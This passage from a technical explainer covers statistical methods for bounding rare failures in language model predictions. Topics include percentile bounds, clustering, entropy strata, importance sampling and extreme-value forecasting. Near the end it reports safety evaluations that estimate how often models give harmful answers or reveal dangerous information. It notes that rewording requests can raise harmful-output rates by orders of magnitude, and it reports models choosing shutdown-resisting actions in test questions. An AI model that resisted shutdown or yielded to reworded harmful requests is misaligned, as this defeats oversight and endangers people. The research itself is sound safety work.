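The slack is a safety margin. The sample's 99th percentile would be below the true one about half the time, so the tester uses a higher percentile of the sample. With a slack of 0.005, the tester uses the 99.5th.

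Let r be the place chosen in step 4. The value there can be below the true percentile only if at least r of the n measurements are. Each measurement is below the true percentile with probability p, so the number that are has a binomial distribution. The probability that the bound is valid is therefore:

P(at most r − 1 of n measurements are below the true percentile)

Working backwards from the desired probability gives the sample size. These are some of the sizes that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated:

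| Percentile | Confidence | Slack | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 |
| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 |
| 99th | 99% | 0.005 | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 |

With 1,049 samples, the bound on the 99th percentile is the sixth-largest value. About ten of the values should be above the true 99th percentile, and the bound is valid as long as at least six are.

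A larger slack needs fewer samples but gives a looser bound. In the first row, the bound is the largest of the 59 values. It is below the true 95th percentile only if all 59 measurements are, which has probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%. This is the same calculation as for a clean sample, with "below the 95th percentile" in place of "clean". For the 99th percentile, using the largest value as the bound takes at least 299 samples.

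The exact calculation is worth doing because it requires only 1,049 samples, while Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose formula that also gives a valid sample size, requires 59,915.

Whatever the sample size, a bound on the 99th percentile doesn't limit the worst 1% of inputs.

### Samples that are not independent

The formulas above assume independent positions, but testers usually take many positions from each document. Those positions share a subject and much of their preceding text, so a property that fails at one is more likely to fail at the others. The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if failures within a document are independent, and 1 if the property always fails at either all of a document's positions or none of them.

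The usual correction is the design effect. With m positions per document, it is:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of positions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent positions that would estimate an average equally precisely. Suppose that a tester checks 100,000 tokens, in 1,000 documents of 100 tokens each, and that ρ is 0.05:

DEFF = 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95

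n_eff = 100,000 / 5.95 ≈ 16,800

If all the tokens are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003% for 100,000 independent positions but 0.018% for 16,800.

Kaur considers this second figure only a rough guide, because the design effect describes the variance of an average and not the probability of a clean sample. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each document has its own failure rate and these rates follow a beta distribution. In the example, with an average failure rate of f, the probability that all 100 positions in a document are clean is the product of 100 terms:

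(1 − 19f/19) × (1 − 19f/20) × … × (1 − 19f/118)

The number 19 is 1/ρ − 1. For 1,000 documents, raising the product to the power of 1,000 and setting it equal to 0.05 gives f ≈ 0.0085%. This is about half the bound from the effective sample size, but nearly three times the bound for independent positions.

Both corrections need a value for ρ, which a sample without failures can't provide because it doesn't show how failures would cluster. Clustered standard errors, another common correction, don't help because, like ordinary standard errors, they are zero when every result is the same. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters reached the right level of confidence at every sample size.

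Without a reliable value for ρ, the tester can count documents instead of positions. If 1,000 independent documents have no failures, then at most 0.3% of all documents contain one, with 95% confidence. When documents are equally long, the share of positions that fail can't be higher than the share of documents with a failure, so 0.3% is also an upper bound for positions. This bound holds for any value of ρ, but it is 100 times the bound that 100,000 independent positions would give.

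Repeated answers to the same question also reduce the effective sample size. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for calculating error bars, cites Miller's 2024 finding that standard errors can be more than three times as large once they account for repeated sampling. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a threefold increase means that the effective sample is a ninth of the nominal one.

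Combining inputs can make a sample look far larger than it is. To test a circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each ordinary input with a corrupted one, which supplied the signals from the parts of the network outside the circuit. They drew 1,000 inputs of each kind and tested all one million pairs.

These pairs are not independent, because each input appears in 1,000 of them. Suppose that one in every thousand ordinary inputs makes the circuit fail, whatever the corrupted input. About 37% of the time, a random draw of 1,000 ordinary inputs includes none of these, so none of the one million pairs shows a failure. Treating the pairs as independent, the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.0003%, although the true failure rate is 0.1%.

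Matching the first ordinary input with the first corrupted one, the second with the second, and so on gives 1,000 pairs that share no draws and are therefore independent. If none of them shows a failure, the upper bound is 0.3%. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso likewise suggest treating the million pairs as 1,000 samples, which they consider cautious. With a slack of 0.005, their bound on the 99th percentile then has 93.4% confidence.

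## How averages hide failures on flat and peaked distributions

A random sample can bound the failure rate over a whole domain, but that rate doesn't show where the failures occur. Suppose that a property fails at 10% of the flattest positions, the 5% with the highest entropy, and at 0.01% of all others. The overall failure rate is:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0051

The property therefore holds at 99.5% of positions, but about 98% of its failures are in the 5% of positions with the flattest distributions. A 1,000-token answer with the same proportions would contain about five failures, nearly all of them among its 50 flattest positions.

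If the property failed at 0.51% of positions in both groups, the overall rate would be the same. But in a collection of poems where 30% of positions were that flat, the overall rate would stay at 0.51% with these equal group rates and rise to 3% with the unequal ones.

The mix of flat and peaked distributions can also change within one answer. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models, which are trained only to predict text, continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' average entropy rose as their continuations grew longer. On human-written continuations, their average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual next token) stayed level or fell slightly. If a property fails mostly at flat positions, a test of the first 100 tokens would probably underestimate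 its failure rate in long continuations.

### Why a fixed k loses more at flat positions

When m tokens share all the probability equally, a top-k set with k no greater than m holds k/m of it. For example, a top-50 set holds all the probability if there are 50 such tokens but only half if there are 100.

Real distributions slope more gradually. On the line that Narashiman and colleagues fitted to sorted logits, the probability of the token at rank r is proportional to r^(−α), and a smaller α means a flatter distribution. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that gives:

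| α | Probability outside the top 50 |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4% |
| 1.4 | 16% |
| 1.0 | 61% |
| 0 (all tokens equal) | 99.9% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 divides α by 1.4, which turns the second row into the third. The same 50 tokens stay in the set, but the probability outside it nearly quadruples.

In *HE-SNR*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in records of successful software repairs. The models' ten most probable tokens included the recorded token over 99.6% of the time. When the most probable token was correct, the entropy of the top ten was mostly near zero. When it was wrong, the entropies clustered near ln 2 and ln 3, the values for two and three equally probable options. When the two most probable tokens were both wrong, the entropies centred on about ln 4 in weaker models and peaked at ln 3 in stronger ones.

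The same work found that models had better perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. But their predictions got worse at high-entropy positions, where they were already weak.

Failures can also concentrate in certain kinds of word. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested three GPT-2 models and found that top-50 sets missed 24.4% of the tokens in writers' content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 2.7% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". They attribute such misses to positions where many words are suitable, so the model spreads its probability over all of them and a fixed cutoff removes the one the writer chose.

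A rule that keeps more tokens at flat positions should therefore miss fewer of the writers' tokens. One such rule keeps every token with a probability of at least 0.0003. Of the two 1,000-token distributions in the first section, it keeps one token from the peaked one and all 1,000 from the flat one. On average across five open models, this rule kept 91 tokens per position and missed 4.2% of writers' tokens. Top-p sets with p = 0.9 were about the same size, at 86 tokens, but missed 8.8%.

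### When peaked positions are the weak ones

Other claims may fail at peaked positions. Top-p (nucleus) sampling suggests one such claim, that with probability p the top-p set contains the true next token, the one the writer used. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) tested this claim on OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 30 billion parameters.

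They ran the models on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia and recorded 245,923 next-token distributions. They then gave each position a score, which adds up the probabilities of all tokens at least as probable as the true token y:

s = Σ p(v), over every token v with p(v) ≥ p(y)

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the writer used the third. The score is 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.95, so a top-p set with p = 0.95 must include that token.

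Next, they sorted the positions by entropy into ten equal bins of about 24,600 each. In each bin, they found the threshold that 90% of the scores do not exceed. A threshold above 0.9 means the set must contain more than 90% of the model's probability to capture 90% of the true tokens, which they interpreted as overconfidence.

The OPT models were overconfident in every bin, and most overconfident where entropy was lowest. Larger models were slightly worse than smaller ones. The models were particularly overconfident when the true token was a function word, because they gave most of the probability to a few function words while writers used a wider variety. Neighbouring positions in a sentence are not independent, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test with one token per sentence and got similar results.

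However, the score exaggerates overconfidence at peaked positions, because it cannot be lower than the probability of the most probable token. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.97, and that token follows 97% of the time. The score is then 0.97 in 97% of cases, and the threshold is also 0.97, even though the model's probabilities are perfect.

*Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) describes a score with a random term that can correct this. If the score counts only a random fraction of the true token's probability, a model with perfect probabilities has 90% of its scores below 0.9, no matter how peaked its distributions are.

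A simpler check is coverage, the share of positions at which the set contains the true token. Ravfogel and colleagues also measured coverage and found that sets for p = 0.9 did not reliably contain the true token 90% of the time. This result supports their finding of overconfidence without relying on the score.

Newer measurements look better on average. In the five open models that Garcés Arias and colleagues tested, top-p sets for p = 0.9 contained 92.0% of writers' tokens, and sets for p = 0.95 contained 96.1%. But these figures average over positions at all levels of entropy, so overconfidence at peaked positions could still be offsetting underconfidence at flat ones.

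Tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, can make confident predictions less reliable. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base and tuned models on 22,267 factual questions. The base models gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with high confidence, at most 0.5% of the total. In the tuned models, wrong answers shifted towards confidence of 0.95 or more. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.018 to 0.262.

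In a related result, Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered entropy but increased the loss on human text, and that entropy became too low in the largest tuned models. Testers should therefore look closely at the peaked stratum when they test a claim about how often a tuned model's confident answers are right.

### Average coverage and coverage in each stratum

The method that Ravfogel and colleagues used, conformal prediction, comes with a guarantee. If a tester sets the threshold from the scores of n positions, and the new position is exchangeable with them (meaning that their order carries no information), then:

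P(true token is in the set) ≥ p

The coverage probability p is an average over all positions. If p = 0.9 and the positions are split into ten equal bins, the guarantee can still hold when nine bins have 100% coverage and the tenth has none.

Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, measured how far average coverage can be from the worst case. They tested two OPT models on 1,000 sentences of web text, grouped the positions into 75 bins by set size, and found the coverage of the worst bin. They compared ordinary top-p sets with Ravfogel and colleagues' method, which uses a separate threshold for each entropy bin, and with their own method, which sets a new threshold at each position from the scores of similar earlier positions.

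| Method | Model | Average coverage | Coverage of the worst bin | Average set size, as a share of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | OPT-350M | 89.1% | 71% | 5% |
| Top-p | OPT-1.3B | 89.5% | 0% | 5% |
| Threshold per entropy bin | OPT-350M | 99.1% | 91% | 90% |
| Threshold per entropy bin | OPT-1.3B | 99.1% | 95% | 88% |
| Similar positions | OPT-350M | 93.7% | 83% | 15% |
| Similar positions | OPT-1.3B | 95.1% | 88% | 20% |

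With ordinary top-p sets, the larger model had slightly better average coverage, but in one of its entropy bins the sets never contained the true token. Setting a separate threshold for each bin raised coverage in the worst bin above 90%, but the sets then included about nine-tenths of the vocabulary, so they barely narrowed down the next token.

The worst bin can be very small. Ulmer and colleagues also calculated the average shortfall from the 90% target, weighting each bin by its share of positions:

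shortfall = Σ (share of positions in the bin) × max(0.9 − coverage, 0)

For OPT-1.3B with top-p sets, this came to 0.01. A bin with no coverage adds 0.9 times its share of positions, so the failing bin had at most about 1.7% of positions, allowing for rounding. The coverage of such a small bin needs its own confidence interval, because the failure could be due to chance at a few positions.

How a tester groups positions also matters. Kotla and Kotla checked their sets for the small model Gemma-2B in three groups and found fairly even coverage, from 88.1% to 91.3%. But they grouped positions by the probability the model gave to the true token, which is unknown until that token is seen. A tester who wants to choose positions in advance can use entropy or set size, since both depend only on the model's prediction.

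### Does a tuned model only pick tokens its base model ranked highly?

Researchers disagree about how much tuning changes a model. Some think it changes little, and a strong version of this view is that, at every position, a tuned model picks a token that its base model already ranked highly.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, developed a way to measure this:

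1. Have the tuned model answer a question, always taking its most probable token.
2. At each position, give the base model the same question and the same part of the answer so far.
3. Look up the base model's rank for the token that the tuned model chose.

Across 1,000 questions, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Many of the others were stylistic, such as "However" or the opening words of a safety warning. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and that the tuned model's knowledge comes from the base model.

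These results support a claim about most positions, but they refute the universal claim if "highly" means in the top three. Tokens ranked below third at 7.8% of positions, or about 16 times in a 200-token answer. A claim about the top 100 could still be true, because the percentages don't show how far below third those tokens ranked.

Lin and colleagues found larger differences between the two models near the beginning of an answer. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found in *Nudging* that Llama-2-70B and its chat version also disagreed more on school mathematics problems when the base model was uncertain. When the base model's most probable token had a probability below 0.1, the two models' first choices differed more than 90% of the time.

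At 11% of positions, the base model's most probable token had a probability below 0.5. These positions contained over 80% of the cases in which the base model ranked the chat model's first choice below third. Such cases were therefore at least 32 times as common there as elsewhere:

(0.80/0.11) / (0.20/0.89) ≈ 32

Sampling uncertain positions more heavily would find these failures faster, but up to a fifth of them occurred where the base model gave one token a probability of at least 0.5.

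More recent studies have found similar overall rates. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the count for models trained on reasoning tasks. After supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of the tokens were the base model's top-ranked token, and 5.5% ranked below its top three. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards successful answers, changed the rankings less.

Agreement also depends on how hard the problem is. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a base model with a reference model at five levels of difficulty, using text generated by the reference model. From the easiest level to the hardest, the share of positions where both models had the same first choice fell from 93.11% to 90.79%. The share where the base model's first choice was in the reference model's top three fell from 99.17% to 97.78%. That drop of 1.39 percentage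 points nearly triples the failure rate, from 0.83% to 2.22%.

### Where reinforcement learning changes the predictions

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared the whole distributions of base and tuned models, then tested whether the differences affected the answers. Their main base model was Qwen2.5-32B. They examined two versions of it tuned by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct. One version was tuned with SimpleRL and the other with DAPO, which allows larger changes from the base model.

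The tuned models answered problems from AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, 32 times each. At every position in these answers, Meng and colleagues compared the tuned model's distribution with the base model's, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = ½(p + q)

Unlike KL divergence, this doesn't depend on the order of the distributions, and it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

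The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest at the beginning of an answer and rose slightly again towards the end. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed the distributions at many more positions, so tuning does not always produce such sparse changes. In a smaller model trained with DAPO, the 95th and 99th percentiles of the divergence grew faster during training than the lower percentiles.

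The divergence can be near zero even when the two models rank some tokens differently. Meng and colleagues usually compared only the top-p sets, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. If p is 0.9, and one model gives a token a probability of 0.97 and the other gives it 0.91, both sets contain only that token and the divergence is zero, however the models rank the other tokens. The changes were still sparse in checks that used estimates of the full distributions. But even a full comparison can miss a large change in rank where the distribution is flat, as with the KL divergence in the first section.

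Meng and colleagues then examined the positions where the divergence was above 0.1. At about 30% of these, the tuned and base models had the same top token. The tuned model's top token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Tuning had therefore mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible.

For DAPO, however, the base model had given the tuned model's first choice a probability below 0.01 at about 5% of the divergent positions. This almost never happened with SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues suggest that these rare promotions of unlikely tokens may still matter for reasoning, since they were more common in DAPO, the stronger model.

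The two methods also differed in which positions they changed. SimpleRL mostly changed positions where the base model had high entropy, while DAPO changed both high-entropy and low-entropy positions. A tester who examined only flat positions would therefore get a fairly good picture of SimpleRL but miss some of DAPO's changes.

Grouping positions by token doesn't solve this problem. The word "the" was among the most common tokens at divergent positions, but the two models' distributions were nearly the same at most of its occurrences.

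### Swapping a few tokens

To find out whether the divergent positions mattered, Meng and colleagues had one model write most of each answer. Whenever the divergence between the two models exceeded a threshold, the other model supplied the next token, and the first continued from there. The researchers limited the number of these interventions and measured how accuracy changed as they raised the limit.

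| Problems | Tuning method | Model writing most of the text | Tokens swapped | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Tuned | 5% | 25.52% | Below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 3.86% | 8.23% | Above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Tuned | 10.1% | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 7.8% | 8.23% | Above 44% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Tuned | 4.73% | 12.71% | Below 4% |
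| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 1.53% | 5.3% | Above 14% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Tuned | 9.89% | 32% | Below 4.5% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 6.47% | 5% | Above 33% |

The percentages of swapped tokens count only cases where the second model supplied a different token from the first. In the first row, about 29 swapped tokens per answer were enough to lower the SimpleRL model's accuracy to the base model's, about 8%. About 38 tokens from the SimpleRL model raised the base model's accuracy to the SimpleRL model's. On AIME 2025, the base model with about 13 swapped tokens per answer did slightly better than the SimpleRL model alone.

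Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gains from tuning did not depend on a single token. Most of the replacements were sensible, and many would have looked just as good to a human reader, but each became part of the text the model used to predict every later token.

Two models can therefore agree at 95% of positions and still differ threefold in accuracy. The agreement rate counts every position equally, whatever its effect on the answer. But the experiment doesn't show that an arbitrary 5% of positions would affect accuracy this much, because Meng and colleagues chose the positions where the two models differed most. A swap at a position where the models nearly agree would usually leave the token unchanged.

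Fei and colleagues had earlier found a similar result with a different rule. They let the base model Llama-2-70B write until the probability of its most likely token fell below a threshold, then took the next word from the much smaller Llama-2-7B-chat. This affected around 10% of the output. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 33.8 to 57.9, slightly above the 56.7 of Llama-2-70B's own chat version. Their rule didn't use any comparison with the large chat model, so the base model's uncertainty alone was a good guide to where a different token would help.

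### When a few extreme tokens dominate the mean

In the opening example, the average hid failures because they were rare. A few extreme values can instead make the average much worse than the typical value, as with the mean ranks of writers' tokens in the first section. The same can happen with loss. If 99 tokens have a loss of 0.1 each and one has a loss of 20, the median is 0.1 but the mean is 0.30.

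Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*, studied two cases in which the mean and median cross-entropy (CE), another name for the loss, gave different impressions of a model. In the first, they taught 120 invented facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, using 20 differently worded questions per fact. They tested it on ten other wordings after each of 12 passes through the training data.

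The losses and the test results improved together up to the fifth pass. By the twelfth pass, the mean loss had risen by 60% to 0.346 and the 95th percentile from 1.01 to 1.49, while the median stayed at about 0.0001. The share of wrong answers rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. Most answer tokens were still almost certain, but a small group had become much less probable.

Across the 12 passes, the share of wrong answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the median loss, 0.76 with the 95th percentile and 0.27 with the mean. It had almost no correlation with the 99th percentile (−0.09).

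The second case involved distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. Guo and colleagues trained students of the same size as the teacher on simple children's stories. Some students learned from the teacher's full distributions, and others learned only from its K most probable tokens, whose probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated 200 story continuations from each model from 1 to 5.

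| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile of loss | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, full distribution | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, K = 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, K = 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, K = 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

As K decreased, the median loss fell and the mean loss rose. A student with K = 5 learns to concentrate its probability on a few tokens, which lowers the loss when the true token is one of them and raises it sharply when it isn't. The student with the highest mean loss received the best rating, although the ratings differed only slightly.

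The mean predicted the ratings almost perfectly among models that differed only in size, learning rate and length of training, with a correlation of −0.98. Among the teacher and its students at various stages of training, the mean's correlation with the ratings was only −0.22, while the median's was −0.94. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting several percentiles alongside the mean, because disagreement between them is a sign that typical and extreme losses are moving in different directions.

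The median was the better guide to the quality of the stories, but a high percentile is more useful for testing a universal claim. For example, if a model always gives the true token a probability of at least 0.001, its loss never exceeds 6.91. This is false for the student with K = 5, whose 95th percentile loss of 7.82 means that it gave the true token a probability of about 0.0004 or less at one position in twenty. The teacher's 95th percentile of 5.57 is within the limit, but this doesn't settle the claim for the teacher, because the highest 5% of its losses could still exceed 6.91.

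## Finding failures too rare for uniform sampling

When a property fails mostly in a small group of positions, a tester can find failures faster by sampling that group more heavily. In the example from the previous section, the property fails at 10% of the flattest 5% of positions and at 0.01% of the rest. The overall failure rate is about 0.51%, so the probability that 200 uniform draws contain no failures is:

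(1 − 0.0051)^200 ≈ 0.36

If the tester draws all 200 positions from the flattest 5%, about 10% of the draws will fail, and the probability of finding no failures is about 0.9^200, which is less than one in a billion. That 10% is roughly 20 times the overall failure rate, so a tester who also wants to know the overall rate has to correct for the uneven sampling.

### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling makes this correction with the size of each group:

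1. Divide the domain into strata and work out W, the share of all positions in each stratum.
2. Draw n positions at random from each stratum, where n can differ between strata.
3. Calculate the failure rate f in each stratum.
4. Multiply each rate by the stratum's share and add the results.

overall rate = Σ W f

Suppose the tester draws 100 positions from each of the two strata and finds ten failures among the flat positions and none among the others. The estimated failure rate is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0, or 0.5%. Without the weights, ten failures in 200 draws would give an estimate of 5%.

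The standard error of the weighted estimate is:

SE = √(Σ W² f(1 − f)/n)

With the true rates from the example, the standard error is 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for 200 uniform draws. Uniform sampling would need about eight times as many draws to be equally precise. The best split makes n proportional to W√(f(1 − f)), which here means about 122 flat positions and 78 others, but it is only slightly more precise than 100 of each.

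Stratifying helps less with an upper bound. Finding no failures in the 100 draws from the larger stratum shows only that its failure rate is below about 3%, so it could still add up to 2.8 percentage points to the overall rate. If the tester had found no failures in 200 uniform draws, the upper bound for the whole domain would have been 1.5%.

### If entropy is the wrong variable

The gain depends on whether failures are more common at high-entropy positions. If the property fails at 0.51% of positions in both strata, 200 draws from the high-entropy stratum have a 36% chance of missing every failure, the same as 200 uniform draws. Estimating the overall failure rate from 100 draws per stratum then gives 1.8 times the variance of an estimate from 200 uniform draws, because half the draws go to a stratum with only 5% of the positions.

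The result is worse if the property fails only at the less flat positions. A tester who samples only flat positions will never find a failure, and may mistake this for strong support for the claim. Sampling every stratum prevents this and makes the weighted estimate correct on average, whatever variable defines the strata.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a small story-writing model would produce a toxic story. They had the model generate many stories in parallel. At regular checkpoints they sorted the unfinished stories into bins, then copied some and dropped others until each bin held about the same number. Each bin kept its total weight, so the estimate was correct on average for any choice of bins. They also measured how much a bad choice of bins worsened the estimate.

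For one story opening, the true probability of a toxic story was about 0.0012%. Each estimate used 14,336 samples, and plain sampling with that many would find no toxic stories about 84% of the time. The table compares three ways of choosing the bins. An efficiency of 2 means the method needs half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision.

| Basis for the bins | Estimates of zero | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
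|---|---|---|
| Random | 91% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score of the unfinished story | 6% | 0.38 |
| The model's internal activations, then the toxicity score | 3% | 2.16 |

The toxicity score was less efficient than plain sampling, even though it seems the obvious choice. Liu and colleagues explain that the first words of a story often contain no sign of how it will end. Even with the best bins, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 1.5 times their mean, so a single estimate could be far off.

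Entropy can also be a poor choice because computing it at a position requires running the model there. The same run gives the rank of every token, so stratifying by entropy saves no work in a test of whether "c" is in the top 200. It does save work when the test has a further, more demanding step, such as running a second model or asking a person to judge the output. Otherwise the tester needs a variable that takes less work to obtain, such as the type of text or the entropy from a much smaller model.

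### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives every position its own probability of being drawn. Let p(x) be the probability of drawing position x under ordinary sampling, and q(x) the probability under the tester's method, known as the proposal. Let fail(x) be 1 if the property fails at x and 0 if it holds. The failure rate is then:

f = average of fail(x) × p(x)/q(x), over positions drawn from q

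The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight of a draw. If the tester makes a position ten times as likely to be drawn, a failure there counts for a tenth as much.

Suppose the tester picks a flat position half the time and a non-flat position the other half. Flat positions make up 5% of the domain but 50% of the draws, so each has a weight of 0.05/0.50, or 0.1. Non-flat positions each have a weight of 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. Ten flat failures in 200 draws give an estimated failure rate of 10 × 0.1/200, or 0.5%. One non-flat failure would add 1.9/200, raising the estimate to 1.45%.

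This jump shows the method's main weakness. If the proposal is very unlikely to draw some failures, most samples will miss them and give too low an estimate, while the occasional sample that includes one will give an estimate far too high. If the proposal can never draw them, the estimate is too low on average, however large the sample.

The ideal proposal draws only failures, in proportion to their ordinary probabilities:

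q(x) = p(x) fail(x)/f

Every draw then has weight f, so a single draw would give the failure rate. But the tester would already need to know f and the location of every failure. In practice, testers look for a proposal that favours likely failures, and mix in some ordinary sampling to limit the weights. If a tenth of the draws are ordinary, q(x) is at least p(x)/10 everywhere, so no weight exceeds 10.

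In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful answers, sampling from an altered version of the model that gives them more often. Testing only one answer per request can badly underestimate the risk. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

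Importance sampling matched the estimates from those 10,000 answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the comparison left out requests with no harmful answer in 10,000, so it didn't test the method on the rarest failures. The reference values are also imprecise. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability was 0.00000013 for the original wording and 0.28 for the worst of 25 rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the probability for other wordings.

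### Extrapolating from near misses

A sample with no failures may still contain near misses. For the claim about "c", the margin at a position is the logit of "c" minus the 200th-highest logit among the other tokens. The claim holds wherever the margin is above zero, and a near miss is a position where the margin is only slightly above zero. If the smallest margins become rarer in a regular way as they approach zero, the tester can extrapolate that pattern to estimate how often the margin is zero or less.

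Suppose that 10,000 sampled positions all have positive margins. The margin is below 2.0 at 1% of them and below 1.5 at 0.1%, so lowering the threshold by 0.5 makes such margins ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the margin is below 1.0 at 0.01% of positions, below 0.5 at 0.001% and below zero at 0.0001%, which gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million. Without this extrapolation, finding no failures in 10,000 positions shows only that the rate is below 0.03%.

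The lower figure holds only if the pattern continues. If "c" fails only in an unusual kind of text that is missing from the sample, a tester can't predict those failures from the margins in other text. The extrapolation can also predict failures that don't exist. A normal distribution, for example, gives some probability to every value, so a tester who fits one to the margins will always get a failure rate above zero.

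### Forecasting from a small evaluation

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extrapolation to predict how a model would behave when it received far more queries than its developers had tested. For each test query, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability among a larger number of queries, n:

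1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert this score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

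For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the line passes through a score of −2.5 for the top 1% and −2.0 for the top 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.5 to the highest expected score:

| Number of queries | Highest expected score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.5 | 0.000005 |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | −1.0 | 0.066 |

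The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or very small values. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. In one, the Gumbel family, the probability of exceeding a high score x is approximately exp(−(x − μ)/β), where μ and β are constants, so the logarithm of the probability falls in a straight line as x rises. Jones and colleagues assumed that their scores belonged to this family, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

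Their main tests covered 19 kinds of dangerous information and four of Anthropic's models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest among 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), which suggests that some forecasts were off by a factor of thousands.

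A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. The difference in average error was larger for forecasts of how often queries would exceed a high threshold that few or no test queries had reached, at about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the straight line and 3.7 for the normal distribution.

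Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose actions such as resisting a shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The straight line gave better forecasts than the other method for individual questions, but the two had similar errors for scores that combined ten questions. In another test, they used the forecasts to predict which of two models would find the more dangerous query for the same cost. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, while always picking the more common answer would have been right 54% of the time.

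Because the line depends on only ten queries, a different test set can give quite a different forecast. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is unlikely if users adapt their queries to get around a model's safeguards. The largest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues tested was a factor of 1,000, so forecasts for billions of queries assume that the line continues much further.

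Angell and colleagues also reported accurate forecasts when they used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. They split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could be in both groups, which probably made the task easier than predicting the risk from entirely new requests.

### Tests on small transformers

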